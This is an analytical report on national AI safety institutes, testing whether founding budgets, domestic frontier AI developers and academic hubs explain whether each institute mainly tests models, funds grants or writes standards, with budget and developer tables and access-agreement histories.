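# Budget, domestic AI developers and academic hubs as explanations of what state AI safety institutes do

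## The explanation and what it predicts

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Britain and the United States announced the first two in the autumn of 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the British one on 26 October, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter from his technology secretary to a House of Lords committee. The government published a founding paper on 2 November, during an international AI safety summit it hosted at Bletchley Park. The Biden administration announced the American institute the same week and placed it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, according to the press release *At the Direction of President Biden* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2023).

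Other governments soon followed. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, named Japan, Singapore, Canada and the EU as the next, and reported that observers had begun to speak of a "Bletchley effect". South Korea announced its plans in May 2024, and India and Australia announced theirs in 2025. Some of these bodies have other names. The EU AI Office is mainly a regulator with a safety unit inside it, and Singapore gave the role to an existing university centre.

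On 21 May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, leaders of ten countries and the EU endorsed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the founding document of an international network of institutes. The UK government described the members as publicly backed institutions similar to its own. By September, Germany and Italy, which had signed at Seoul, were no longer on the list of members and Kenya had joined it, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington.

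### Testing, grants and standards

The similarity is easy to overstate, since the institutes spend their time on rather different work. In-house testing means that an institute's own staff evaluate AI models, before or after release. In November 2024 the British and American institutes together tested an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the American company Anthropic, for its biological, cyber and software capabilities, according to Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?*

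Grant-making means paying universities or other outside groups to do safety research. The British institute does this through its Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants, which Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) cite in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* as one way institutes build up the research field.

Standards work means writing guidelines, measurement methods and technical standards for others to use. In July 2024 the American institute published a draft on managing the misuse of "dual-use" foundation models, general-purpose systems that could also be used for harm. The draft covers the main threat profiles, how to set risk thresholds and how to protect models from theft.

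The word "evaluation" can refer to either testing or standards work. Running a test on a model counts as testing, while comparing test methods or writing them down for companies to follow counts as standards work. Japan's institute listed examining evaluation methods among its tasks, yet announced that it would do no research and development of its own, as Araujo and colleagues note.

The main surveys of 2024 do not explain why one government chose the first and another the second, and two of them say so. Araujo and colleagues call the question of why institutes emerged "beyond the scope" of their brief. Alex Petropoulos, in the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a comparison based on documents and interviews, lists the reasons for the institutes' goals among the questions he leaves unanswered. Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *AISIs’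 Roles in Domestic and International Governance*, collected the roles that workshop participants thought institutes could fill, not the reasons a given institute fills one of them. OMFIF's *National approaches to AI safety diverge in focus* (2024) found that most countries were still gathering information. These surveys are useful descriptions, but none proposes the three-factor explanation as a whole, though parts of it appear in passing.

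### Three claims

According to the explanation, three things determine what an institute does: its budget, the presence of leading AI developers in the country, and the strength of the country's academic AI centres. These are best treated as separate claims, because each involves a different mechanism and could be false even if the others are true.

The claim about money is the simplest. Testing an advanced model requires specialised engineers and a lot of computing, and a government has to pay for both. In the UK AI Safety Institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers wrote that evaluations would depend on access to computing and that talent was "a key input". The institute adopted its team's combined years of frontier AI experience as its core performance measure, and reported a rise from 150 to 168 between November and January of its first winter.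 In *AI Safety Institutes*, a guest article for the OECD's AI policy site, Variengien and Martinet (2024) point out that institutes compete for such people with very well-funded companies, and that not every country has the money and expertise to evaluate the latest systems.

If the claim is right, then, institutes that mainly test should rank near the top by annual budget. For a multi-year sum, the annual budget is the total divided by the stated period, so 50 million over five years counts as 10 million a year, less than 20 million for one year. A rich institute that spends most of its money on grants would count against the claim, and so would a poor one that mainly tests.

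Even if institutes with larger budgets always did more testing, that would not show that the money led to the testing, because a government that has already decided to test will ask its treasury for more money to cover the expense. Only the order of the decisions can separate the two explanations. Budgets also vary less than the explanation requires. CSIS put most annual budgets at around $10 million and Britain's at roughly £50 million, so budget may well distinguish Britain from the rest but explain little about how the rest differ from one another.

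The claim about developers concerns frontier developers, companies that train general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of the day. Their presence in a country is supposed to help its institute in several ways, most directly with access to models. Most institutes have no legal power to demand a model, so they rely on access agreements, under which a developer voluntarily lets an institute examine its systems, sometimes before release. The British founding paper said that the institute's evaluations would depend on such access. Araujo and colleagues suggest that government status helped institutes negotiate, because a company that refused risked stronger enforcement later. That threat is presumably stronger when it comes from the company's home government.

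Developers also create a pool of experienced people in the cities where they work. The American institute established a presence in the San Francisco area, as the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* reported in May 2024, and the British institute opened an office in the city too. Lastly, home companies can create political demand for a testing body. In October 2024 Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others signed a letter urging Congress to establish the American institute in law. Because the letter came almost a year after the institute was founded, it is evidence that companies wanted the institute to last, but not of why the government set it up to do testing.

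If the claim is right, institutes in countries with a frontier developer should mainly test models, and institutes elsewhere should mainly do something else. One institute that tests seriously in a country without such a developer would count against the claim, and several would refute it. The claim is weakest in its assumption that the developer must be domestic. The British institute's San Francisco office suggests that an institute can go to where the talent is. Petropoulos also reports, anecdotally, that some companies told him they worked with the British institute because it did the best work. If access depends on the quality of an institute's work, it may depend indirectly on money, and the location of the companies matters less than the claim implies.

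Araujo and colleagues come closest to stating these two claims together. They thought the EU and Canada were unlikely to work at the forefront of evaluations, "considering their level of resourcing, talent, and access to top AI companies". This one-sentence forecast covers two jurisdictions, and they did not test it.

The remaining claim concerns academic hubs, meaning established, publicly supported centres or networks of university AI research, such as Canada's Mila, Vector Institute and Amii. A hub already has researchers, students and a payroll, so it can begin spending a grant within months, while a new agency would still be advertising its first posts. A government with strong hubs should therefore tend to favour grants, and one without them should find few places to send the money. A country with strong hubs whose institute does its own testing would count against the claim, as would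 a country with no significant hub whose institute makes grants.

Here the mechanism is open to doubt, because a hub can just as well push an institute the other way. The British taskforce that became the institute took on academics, including David Krueger and Yarin Gal, as research leads, so universities supplied staff for an in-house team. The British founding paper also committed the institute to research that academia and industry were not pursuing. By that reasoning, a strong university sector is a reason for the state to do different work from the universities.

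The claims can also conflict. Taken literally, they predict that an institute in a rich country with frontier developers and excellent universities will both mainly test and mainly give grants. Unless one claim takes precedence, either outcome in Britain or the United States would seem to confirm the explanation. The most sensible order is to apply the hub claim only where money and developers are lacking, though this amends the explanation and makes the hub claim much narrower.

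None of the three factors specifically predicts standards work, which is left as the default for an institute with little money, no domestic developers and no strong academic hub. This is a gap because the host body, meaning the ministry, agency, laboratory or university in which a government places its institute, is an obvious rival explanation. CSIS notes that different home institutions may affect the institutes' focus and capacity. An institute inside a standards agency might write standards regardless of its budget.

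### Deciding what an institute mainly does

Testing these claims requires first identifying each institute's core function, defined here as the activity that takes most of its early money and staff and yields its first main outputs. Spending and staffing are the primary evidence, and outputs serve as a check. If a government publishes no breakdown of spending and staffing, the classification relies on outputs and is less certain. If spending and outputs indicate different functions, the institute counts as mixed and supports none of the claims. Mandates, plans and signed agreements count only once they have led to some work.

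The explanation concerns a government's early choice of what its institute does, and governments sometimes change their minds. British ministers shifted their institute's mandate twice in 15 months and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). An institute's later work is therefore poor evidence of the early choice.

An invented case shows why the mandate alone misleads. Suppose a country called Norland founds an institute with 10 million a year and twelve staff, and the founding decree names testing advanced models as the institute's first task. In the first year, the institute sends 7 million to universities, eight of the twelve staff run the calls for proposals, and the main result is a list of 25 funded projects. Two engineers try out some published test software and release nothing. The rule classes this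 as a grant-making institute, although the decree describes a testing one. If Norland also has a famous university centre and no frontier developer, the case supports both the developer claim and the hub claim when coded by the rule, but counts against both when coded by the decree.

Real mandates have the same defect. The American announcement gave the institute the lead on AI safety, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models", but then listed mostly standards tasks. CSIS, working from public statements, found that most network members intended to focus on the same seven of nine possible functions, so comparing mandates leaves almost no difference to explain. By October 2024, all three "first wave" institutes (Britain, the United States and Japan) had announced work on evaluations, but Araujo and colleagues found that only the British one had published significant results.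 Their own overview table lists "evaluations" as the activity of Canada's institute, based on a partnership document between Britain and Canada, when Canada had issued no public updates about the institute. Petropoulos likewise warns that stated goals may differ from visible actions.

### What a dozen cases can show

Between 2023 and 2025, roughly a dozen governments founded an AI safety institute or gave the role to an existing body. Three factors, each present or absent, can combine in eight ways, which leaves one or two countries per combination and some combinations empty. With so few cases, a single disputed classification can remove most of the evidence for an explanation. Suppose that two of twelve countries have frontier developers, that four of the twelve institutes mainly test, and that both developer countries are among the four. Chance alone would produce that match one time in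 eleven. If one of those two institutes is reclassified as a standards body, three testing institutes remain, one of them in a developer country, and chance would produce at least as good a match five times in eleven.

The cases are not independent either. Araujo and colleagues describe the first-wave institutes as heavily influenced by the British process that led to Bletchley. If Japan copied a British idea, the two institutes are partly a single observation, and their similarities may reflect imitation more than any of the three factors.

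The factors are also hard to separate because they tend to occur together. Wealthy countries are more likely to have large public budgets, AI companies and strong universities, so a pattern that seems to support one factor usually supports the others too. The United States is a rare exception, since most frontier developers are American but its institute began with only about $10 million. This one case helps, but it cannot show which factor explains what institutes do in other countries.

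Finally, each institute does several things. The British one named three core functions at the start and soon had 22 partner organisations for its evaluations, according to the UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*. *What might the Canadian AI Safety Institute look like?*, from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, highlights the British institute's funding opportunities and partnerships as well as its testing. The American institute had a consortium of about 280 members in its first year, and the U.S. Department of Commerce counted new guidance and software among that year's results. Elizabeth Kelly, then the American institute's director, argued that research, testing and guidance reinforce one another. If she is right, an institute that tests will also need to fund research and write guidance, and labelling each institute by a single function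 understates how much they have in common. The institutes still divide money and staff differently, and the explanation has to account for that difference. With so few cases, a dated founding document in which an official gives a reason for the division is better evidence than one more match in a cross-country table.

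## Founding budgets compared

If budget determines what an institute does, the institutes that mainly test models should have the largest annual budgets. This is hard to check because one government announces a sum for a single year, another announces a sum for five years, and several announce no sum. The public figures give an annual budget only for Britain, the United States and Canada.

On 24 April 2023, British ministers announced £100 million of "initial start-up funding" for the taskforce that later became the UK's institute, but they gave no period for it, according to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million in its spending bill for the 2024 fiscal year, though the institute may have received less, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*. Canada's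 institute started with C$50 million over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024).

Much less budget information is available for the other founders. The EU AI Office had €46.5 million for its setup, which came from existing budgets, according to the Centre for Future Generations. Singapore's Digital Trust Centre received a setup grant of S$50 million in 2022, two years before it took on the role of a safety institute, and the amount left by then does not appear to be public. Japan had not disclosed a figure when OMFIF compared four institutes in June 2024. The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November* describes the Korean plan in detail but gives no budget for the institute.

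India and Australia announced their institutes too late to be included in the main surveys. QOSHE's *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (2026), an opinion article, proposes expanding the Australian institute with up to A$100 million a year. This figure does not indicate the institute's founding budget.

| Jurisdiction | Headline sum | Period | Annual budget | Source | Core function (provisional) |
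|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | £100m at first, then yearly funding | None stated for the first sum; yearly funding to 2030 | About £50m (US$65m) | UK government; CSIS | In-house testing |
| US | Up to US$10m | One fiscal year | Up to US$10m | Senate Democrats | Testing and standards work |
| Canada | C$50m (US$36m) | Five years | C$10m (US$7m) | Government of Canada | Grant-making |
| EU | €46.5m | Not stated | Unknown | Centre for Future Generations | Regulation, with codes of practice |
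| Singapore | S$50m (US$37m), from 2022 | Not stated | Unknown | Centre for Future Generations | Unsettled: research, some testing |
| Japan | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Unknown | OMFIF | Standards work |
| France | Unclear | Unclear | Unknown | Centre for Future Generations | Unsettled: evaluation research planned |
| Korea | None in the announced plan | None | Unknown | The Asia Business Daily | Unsettled: evaluation, policy and technical research planned |
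| India | None in the 2024 surveys | None | Unknown | None | Not classified |
| Australia | None in the 2024 surveys | None | Unknown | None | Not classified |

Most entries in the last column are based on outputs and task lists. Japan's entry, for example, follows the provisional task list in a plan from its economy ministry, *AI安全性確保に関する調査・分析・普及展開事業* (経済産業省, 2025). The list consists of surveys, draft standards and guidance, the study of evaluation methods, and liaison with institutes abroad.

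### £100 million against C$50 million

At the exchange rates OMFIF used in mid-2024, Britain's £100 million was worth about US$127 million and Canada's C$50 million about US$36 million. Britain's headline sum was about three and a half times Canada's, but the comparison depends heavily on the period each sum covers.

Canada's C$50 million covers five years, which makes C$10 million a year, or about US$7 million. CSIS put the British institute's budget at about £50 million a year, or US$65 million, roughly nine times as much. The headline totals make the gap look much smaller because Canada's covers five years, while Britain's would last only two at £50 million a year.

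This calculation assumes that the £100 million was not meant to last until 2030, but one of the main surveys, by Araujo and colleagues, suggests that it was. Its overview table lists the British institute's funding as "£100 million until 2030". If that were the total, it would have averaged about £14 million (US$19 million) a year over the seven financial years from 2023–24. Britain's annual budget would still have been the largest, but by a much smaller margin, at about twice the American budget and less than three times Canada's.

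Araujo and colleagues took the figure from a Centre for Future Generations brief, whose table reads "100 million GBP, funding secured until 2030". The table is ambiguous, but the brief's text clearly describes an initial investment of over £100 million and a commitment to maintain the institute's yearly 2024–25 funding until 2030. The UK government had promised this in the founding paper, which continues the taskforce's 2024–25 funding "as an annual amount for the rest of this decade". At £50 million a year, the six financial years from 2024–25 to 2029–30 would come to £300 million. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, reports £66 million per financial year, which also rules out £100 million as the total.

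The British figure is still uncertain. The founding paper does not give the size of the 2024–25 funding, so the £50 million depends on CSIS's unnamed sources. The first £100 million was also not all meant for safety research. According to the April 2023 announcement, the taskforce would invest it in infrastructure for foundation models and in public service procurement, with the first pilots in public services. When the taskforce became the institute, its work on new uses of AI in the public sector stayed with the ministry, and presumably some of the money did too.

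None of this changes the ranking. Britain's annual budget would have to be below £8 million to match the American one, and on any reading of the documents it is far higher.

### Similar money, different work

Annual budget figures for three institutes allow a small test of the prediction. Britain's institute has the largest budget and mainly does testing. The United States' institute is second and does both testing and standards work. Canada's has the smallest budget and mainly gives grants. The budget explanation predicts this order, which gives it some support, though with only three institutes, chance alone would produce the same order one time in six.

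The sizes of the gaps between the three budgets fit the claim less well. Britain had more than six times the American budget, yet both institutes took on testing. The American and Canadian budgets were close, at US$10 million and US$7 million, yet the two institutes took on different functions. The American money was meant to support standards for the safety, security and testing of models, along with testing environments for researchers. Canada put over half of its money into research funding. If the annual budget determined the core function, Britain's institute should have been the one that differed, because its budget was much larger than the other two.

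The claim could still hold if the minimum cost of a testing institute lay between US$7 million and US$10 million, which is about 40 percent more. That is possible, but the threshold would be rather convenient, and the comparison would also need to account for local prices. The American institute set up in the San Francisco area, where it had to compete with the leading AI companies for engineers, so its money probably bought less testing than it would have in Montreal or Edmonton.

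An institute's own budget leaves out the staff and facilities it can borrow. The American institute had only about a dozen staff of its own in October 2024, by Araujo and colleagues' count, but it belonged to an agency with laboratories and measurement scientists, and it could call on the companies and organisations in its consortium. Its work may therefore have cost well over $10 million. The Canadian institute could borrow too. The Government of Canada gave the National Research Council, a federal research organisation with over 20 years of work in applied AI, a separate stream of projects on government priorities such as cybersecurity. If the government had wanted a testing team, it could have built one there.

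Canada's five-year funding should also have favoured testing, since the institute could offer engineers lasting posts and develop test software over several generations of models. The American institute depended on a yearly vote in Congress, which the Centre for Future Generations considered a comparatively weak position. If secure funding mattered for building a team, Canada was better placed to build one, but it chose to pay outside researchers instead.

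The comparison counts against the idea that the size of an institute's budget determines what it does. But it covers only one pair of countries, and they differ in other ways that could explain why their institutes do different work, most obviously in their AI companies and research institutes. Canada also launched its institute a year after the other two, when both were visibly working on evaluations, and might have looked for something else to do.

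### How alike the institutes were in 2024

CSIS reported in October 2024 that the institutes had budgets near $10 million and overlapping functions. This is a problem for the claim that budget explains what an institute does, even in Britain, which had several times the usual budget but announced much the same functions as everyone else.

For budgets and staff, CSIS supplemented its review of public statements with private conversations with unnamed officials. This is a sensible way to study organisations that were only months old, and officials may say things in private that their governments have not published. However, nobody else can check the figure for a typical budget.

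The published sums only loosely support the figure of $10 million a year. Of the ten network members, Kenya and Australia had not yet said whether they would found an institute. CSIS described the period of Canada's funding as unspecified, although the Centre for Future Generations had already given it as five years. The setup money would average $10 million a year only if it lasted about five years in the EU and nearly four in Singapore. For Japan, $10 million looks too high. The Cabinet Office (内閣府) later described the budget and staff of Japan's institute as overwhelmingly smaller than those of the British and American ones, which would be surprising if Japan had started level with the United States.

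The institutes appear similar in size when measured by staff. CSIS reported 20 to 30 people at the more established ones and expected about 50 in the EU AI Office's safety unit. 平本 (2024), in *AI 規制について*, a lecture by Kenji Hiramoto, the Japanese institute's deputy director, gives about 60 for the EU office as a whole, 30 to 40 for institutes in other countries and 25 or 26 for Japan. The British institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). Japan therefore had nearly as many staff as Britain had technical researchers, so headcount can hardly explain why the Japanese institute studied standards and evaluation methods while the British team tested models.

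The nine functions on the CSIS list include technical research, testing and forming consortia, but not paying outside researchers. An institute that gave all its money to universities could have been listed as doing research, just like one that did the research itself. The comparison therefore could not detect the largest difference between Canada and the United States, and its finding of similar functions is no evidence that the institutes divided their money in similar ways.

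Microsoft, which funded the CSIS report, develops AI models, belongs to the American institute's consortium and signed the letter asking Congress to give that institute a legal basis. CSIS recommends that the network proceed and that the United States lead it, and a finding that the members are much alike supports those recommendations. There is no sign that the funding affected the budget figures, and the British figure is consistent with what the institute has since reported. The judgement that the institutes are strongly similar is more open to influence, because it depends on which functions the researchers chose to list.

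### What a testing team and a grant programme cost

Budget could still limit what an institute does, if testing is too expensive for a small one. To illustrate with invented prices, suppose that each employee costs C$200,000 a year including overheads, that a testing team needs C$2 million for computing and C$1 million for secure premises and equipment, and that three people can run a grant programme.

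| Yearly cost (illustration only) | Testing team of 30 | 60 grants of C$100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | C$6.0m | C$0.6m |
| Computing | C$2.0m | None |
| Premises and equipment | C$1.0m | None |
| Grants | None | C$6.0m |
| Total | C$9.0m | C$6.6m |

The totals are similar, and an institute with C$10 million a year could afford either, though not both. A smaller budget reduces testing more than grants, because a testing team has fixed costs that it must meet before it can test anything, while a grant programme can be almost any size. With C$10 million, the institute can pay for 35 testers or 94 grants. With C$5 million, it can pay for 44 grants but only ten testers, because computing and premises take C$3 million of the testing budget.

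At these prices, Canada's budget could have paid for a team about as large as Britain's in May 2024. This estimate depends on salaries and on who pays for computing. If each employee cost C$400,000, which is plausible when AI companies are competing for the same people, C$10 million would pay for only 17 testers. The British institute received priority access to the country's publicly funded AI computing, so its own budget did not have to cover all of its computing.

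Real institutes seem to have cost more per head than this illustration. A British budget of £50 million comes to over £1.5 million for each of the roughly 30 researchers on the technical team, and US$10 million for about a dozen American staff comes to roughly US$800,000 each. Some of that money will have paid for policy staff, outside contractors and recruits who had not yet arrived, so these figures don't show what one tester costs. They do suggest that a serious testing programme needs more than salaries and a few servers, and that a limit around the Canadian budget is plausible.

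Britain's research grants show what a larger budget makes possible. In May 2024 the technology secretary offered researchers up to £8.5 million for work on how society can adapt to AI, according to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*. The AI Security Institute opened the call that October, with up to £200,000 for each applicant, enough for 42 grants of the maximum size. The programme was worth about US$11 million, more than the Canadian institute's entire annual budget and about as much as Congress had given the American one.

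A grant programme as large as Canada's whole institute would have taken about a sixth of one year's budget at the British institute, or less if the payments were spread over several years. The British institute could therefore fund such a programme and still mainly do testing, while Canada had to choose between the two. Budget may determine whether an institute has to specialise, but not what it specialises in. This claim is weaker than the one under test, but it fits all three countries better.

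経済産業省's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), another plan from the economy ministry, says the safety and security functions of Japan's institute are insufficient because its staffing and budget are weak. It contrasts Japan with Britain, whose institute develops its own evaluation tools. This is the most direct official statement that money restricts what an institute can do. However, it comes from a plan for spending a supplementary budget, and a ministry that wants to expand a programme has an incentive to present money as the obstacle.

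### When the decision comes before the money

A large budget may also result from a decision to test. In the illustration, a government that wanted 30 testers would ask its treasury for C$9 million, and one that wanted 20 grants would ask for C$2.6 million. A table of the two institutes would show that the richer one tests and the poorer one gives grants, but the budgets would not explain the difference, because each government would have chosen what its institute does before asking for the money.

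In December 2025, Japan's ruling party set a task for the country's AI safety institute and then sought the money for it. 自民党's *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025), a set of urgent proposals for the institute, begins with the goal that developers around the world should commission it to evaluate their frontier models before release. The requests for capacity follow from that goal. A Cabinet Office paper, 内閣府's *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）*, quotes the party as asking for an increase from 30 staff to 60 and a financial base to support the expanded work. It also records the prime minister's instruction to aim for 200 people, as in Britain. All this happened nearly two years after Japan founded the institute, so it cannot explain the original choice of task.

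The American institute also was given its task before its funding. Two months after the Commerce Department announced the institute, four senators asked for $10 million to establish it, according to *Young Leads Effort to Ensure U.S. Leadership in AI Innovation* (2024), from Senator Todd Young's office. When Congress agreed, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, called the sum a "down payment" on an executive order that President Biden had issued the year before. The order was reversed in Britain, where the first £100 million came before the institute and its testing mandate.

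The American case also fits poorly with the reverse explanation. If a decision to test leads to a large budget, the United States should have had one, but it got $10 million. The administration requested an increase of $47.7 million for the 2025 fiscal year, covering the institute and related work on AI research, standards and testing, so the decision may have led to a larger request after a delay. But in the American system, one branch of government can set the institute's task and request money for it while another decides the budget. That division can keep the task from determining the budget, or the budget from determining the task.

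Another possibility is that neither budget nor function causes the other. A prime minister who regards advanced AI as an urgent danger may want both a testing team and a large budget for it, while a less worried leader may want neither. Budget and function would then be correlated across countries because both depend on how seriously a government takes the risk. A less worried government given more money would not necessarily test models, and might just as well fund more grants or guidance.

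Early funding can also pay for testing that then helps to secure later funding. The British founding paper made the yearly funding conditional on the institute "demonstrating the continued requirement for that level of public funds". An institute under that condition has to justify its budget, and publishing test results is an obvious way to do so. By 2026 it would be very hard to tell from the budget figures alone whether the funding or the testing came first.

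Money that a body received for some other purpose is a better guide to whether budget shapes function, because nobody can have set the sum to pay for a later decision to take up testing. Singapore comes closest to this case. Its centre had its S$50 million in 2022, before any government had founded an AI safety institute, so the grant cannot have been a response to the role the centre took on in 2024. If the centre had then turned mainly to testing with the money it already had, that would be evidence that budget shapes function. The available descriptions differ on whether it did. Araujo and colleagues list its activity simply as research, while the Centre for Future Generations also credits Singapore with having red-teamed a frontier model, meaning that testers deliberately attacked it to find its weaknesses. Without the period of the grant or the balance left in 2024, even this case cannot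 show whether the centre still had grant money when it took on the new role.

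## Countries with and without frontier developers

The United States and Canada gave their institutes similar annual budgets but different work. The most obvious other difference between the two countries is their AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were training models at or near the frontier when the American institute opened, while Canada's best-known developer, Cohere, sold businesses language models that were some way behind. According to the developer claim, this difference decided what the two institutes did, and the same pattern should appear in other countries.

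### Classifying the countries

Many countries have a company that trains some kind of language model, so whether a country counts as having a frontier developer depends on the threshold. A strict threshold includes only developers that had trained a model close to the best in the world by the time their government founded its institute. A lower one includes any company that trains and sells its own general-purpose models. European law sets a numerical threshold, with separate requirements for developers of models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. CSIS noted in 2024 that almost all of those developers were American.

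| Jurisdiction | Institute founded | Main developers then | Strict, by location | Strict, by ownership | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 2023 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UK | 2023 | Google DeepMind | Yes | No | Yes |
| China | 2025 | DeepSeek, Alibaba | Yes, narrowly | Yes, narrowly | Yes |
| France and the EU | 2024 | Mistral | No | No | Yes |
| Canada | 2024 | Cohere | No | No | Yes |
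| Korea | 2024 | Naver, LG | No | No | Yes |
| Japan | 2024 | NTT, Preferred Networks | No | No | Yes |
| India | 2025 | Sarvam AI | No | No | Borderline |
| Singapore | 2024 | None of comparable scale | No | No | No |
| Australia | 2025 | None of comparable scale | No | No | No |

China qualifies under the strict threshold mainly because the Chinese association appeared weeks after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. R1 came close to OpenAI's best public model on several tests. China would probably not have qualified a year earlier.

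Britain's place among countries with frontier developers depends on one company. DeepMind's founders set it up in London in 2010 and later sold it to Google. Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister, has said he does not regret letting Britain's leading AI company pass into foreign ownership (Dunn, 2026, *Nick Clegg is not sorry about the AI revolution*). In City AM's *UK is of 'marginal relevance'*, he also argues that nobody trains large language models in Britain. Clegg sits on the board of an AI infrastructure company and used to work for Meta, so he is not a neutral judge. If he is right, Britain has the researchers but neither owns the company nor hosts the training of large language models.

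The claim fits these six bodies reasonably well under the strict threshold if developers are counted by location. Britain's institute mainly tests models, the American one partly does, and the Canadian, Japanese and EU bodies mainly do other things. Only China, whose association does no known testing of its own, counts against the claim. If developers are counted by ownership, Britain becomes a second and more damaging exception, because the institute that does the most testing would be in a country with no frontier developer of its own. Under the lower threshold, the Canadian, Japanese and EU bodies should be testing too, so four of the six count against the claim.

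The claim holds only if the threshold is high and DeepMind counts as British. A developer's location is also hard to define. Meta has an AI laboratory in Paris, so France would qualify if a large research office were enough. Counting DeepMind as British makes sense only if an institute gains something from a nearby developer that it could not get from a distant one.

### Who gave access, and on what terms

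TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street in May 2023 and persuaded each to promise his government access to new models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco. The American institute announced its agreements with them in August 2024, fifteen months after the meeting, in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

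The American institute did not exist until November 2023, which explains part of the delay, but it then took another nine months to sign agreements with two American companies. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that by May 2024 it had already tested a frontier model before release. A government evidently did not need to be a developer's home government to get access to its models, and being one did not make access quick.

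The British promise was vague at first. Officials asked for the models' weights, the numerical parameters of a trained network, and the companies refused, partly because other governments would then want them too. Officials soon found that they could run their planned tests through a chat interface, but they worried that a company might watch the tests and adjust its model to pass them. TIME describes a compromise in which the companies kept no logs of the tests and did not require individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers entered no classified information. To find out whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, the testers asked about a harmless one that required the same skills.

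DeepMind does not seem to have offered the institute better terms than the American companies did. The institute tested DeepMind's Gemini Ultra before release, as it did OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without first giving it to the institute. That September, *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) reported fears in civil society that DeepMind was failing to keep its commitments, while OpenAI and Anthropic were building closer relationships with the testing bodies. If a nearby headquarters secured access, DeepMind should have been the most dependable of the three.

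| Developer | Headquarters | British institute | American institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | San Francisco | Promise in May 2023; o1 tested before release | Agreement in August 2024 |
| Anthropic | San Francisco | Promise in May 2023; Claude 3.5 Sonnet tested before release | Agreement in August 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | London | Promise in May 2023; Gemini Ultra tested before release | Agreement in May 2026 |
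| Microsoft | Redmond | Agreement in May 2026 | Agreement in May 2026 |

A government may be able to test models more deeply when their developers are based in its own country. The American institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, which the British testers' early arrangement did not. Developers frequently supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, and the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. SC Media reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained his company's 2024 agreement by writing that testing should happen "at the national level" and that the US needed to continue to lead.

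In practice, however, the gap between the two institutes has been small. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI gave both institutes models, documentation, non-public tools and details of their safeguards, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Microsoft signed agreements with both in the same month. Its British agreement covers high-risk capabilities and safeguards, as well as research on how chatbots deal with users in sensitive contexts, according to Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. The two governments had also agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them, according to UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. An institute can therefore obtain some access through an ally.

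Companies have also said they work with the British institute because of the quality of its work, according to the Centre for Future Generations, which gave no names or numbers. This is weak evidence, since a company has little to lose by complimenting a government body that tests its products. But it is consistent with what happened in 2026, when Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous to release. The British institute was the only body outside the United States to get access, according to an article from CEPA, a Washington think tank, whose author holds a policy fellowship funded by Google. The article links Britain's strong partnership with the American government to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Canada and Australia are also members but did not get access, so an alliance with Washington cannot have been enough.

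Britain could also offer the companies business. In February 2025 it signed a deal with Anthropic on using AI in public services (Meyer, 2025, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*). According to Tech Policy Press, a later memorandum with OpenAI covered possible investment in data centres and the use of OpenAI's technology in areas such as justice, and allowed for more work with the institute. A government that buys AI has some bargaining power even over foreign companies, though these deals came well after the first promises of access.

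Because access is voluntary, the companies can set its limits. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* points out that evaluators who do not know what is in a model's training data find it very hard to rule out unforeseen dangers. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, told TIME that with the access he then had, some experiments could be done only inside the companies. He also said that the institute had to stay on good terms with the companies because the system was purely voluntary.

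### Recruiting from the laboratories

Proximity to frontier developers probably helps an institute more with hiring than with access. When Ian Hogarth became chair of the British taskforce in June 2023, the technology ministry employed one AI researcher. Within a year the institute had a sizeable technical team, led by experienced people from the leading companies. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had led the governance team at OpenAI. Irving and Chris Summerfield, a research director, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, according to UK AISI's *About* page.

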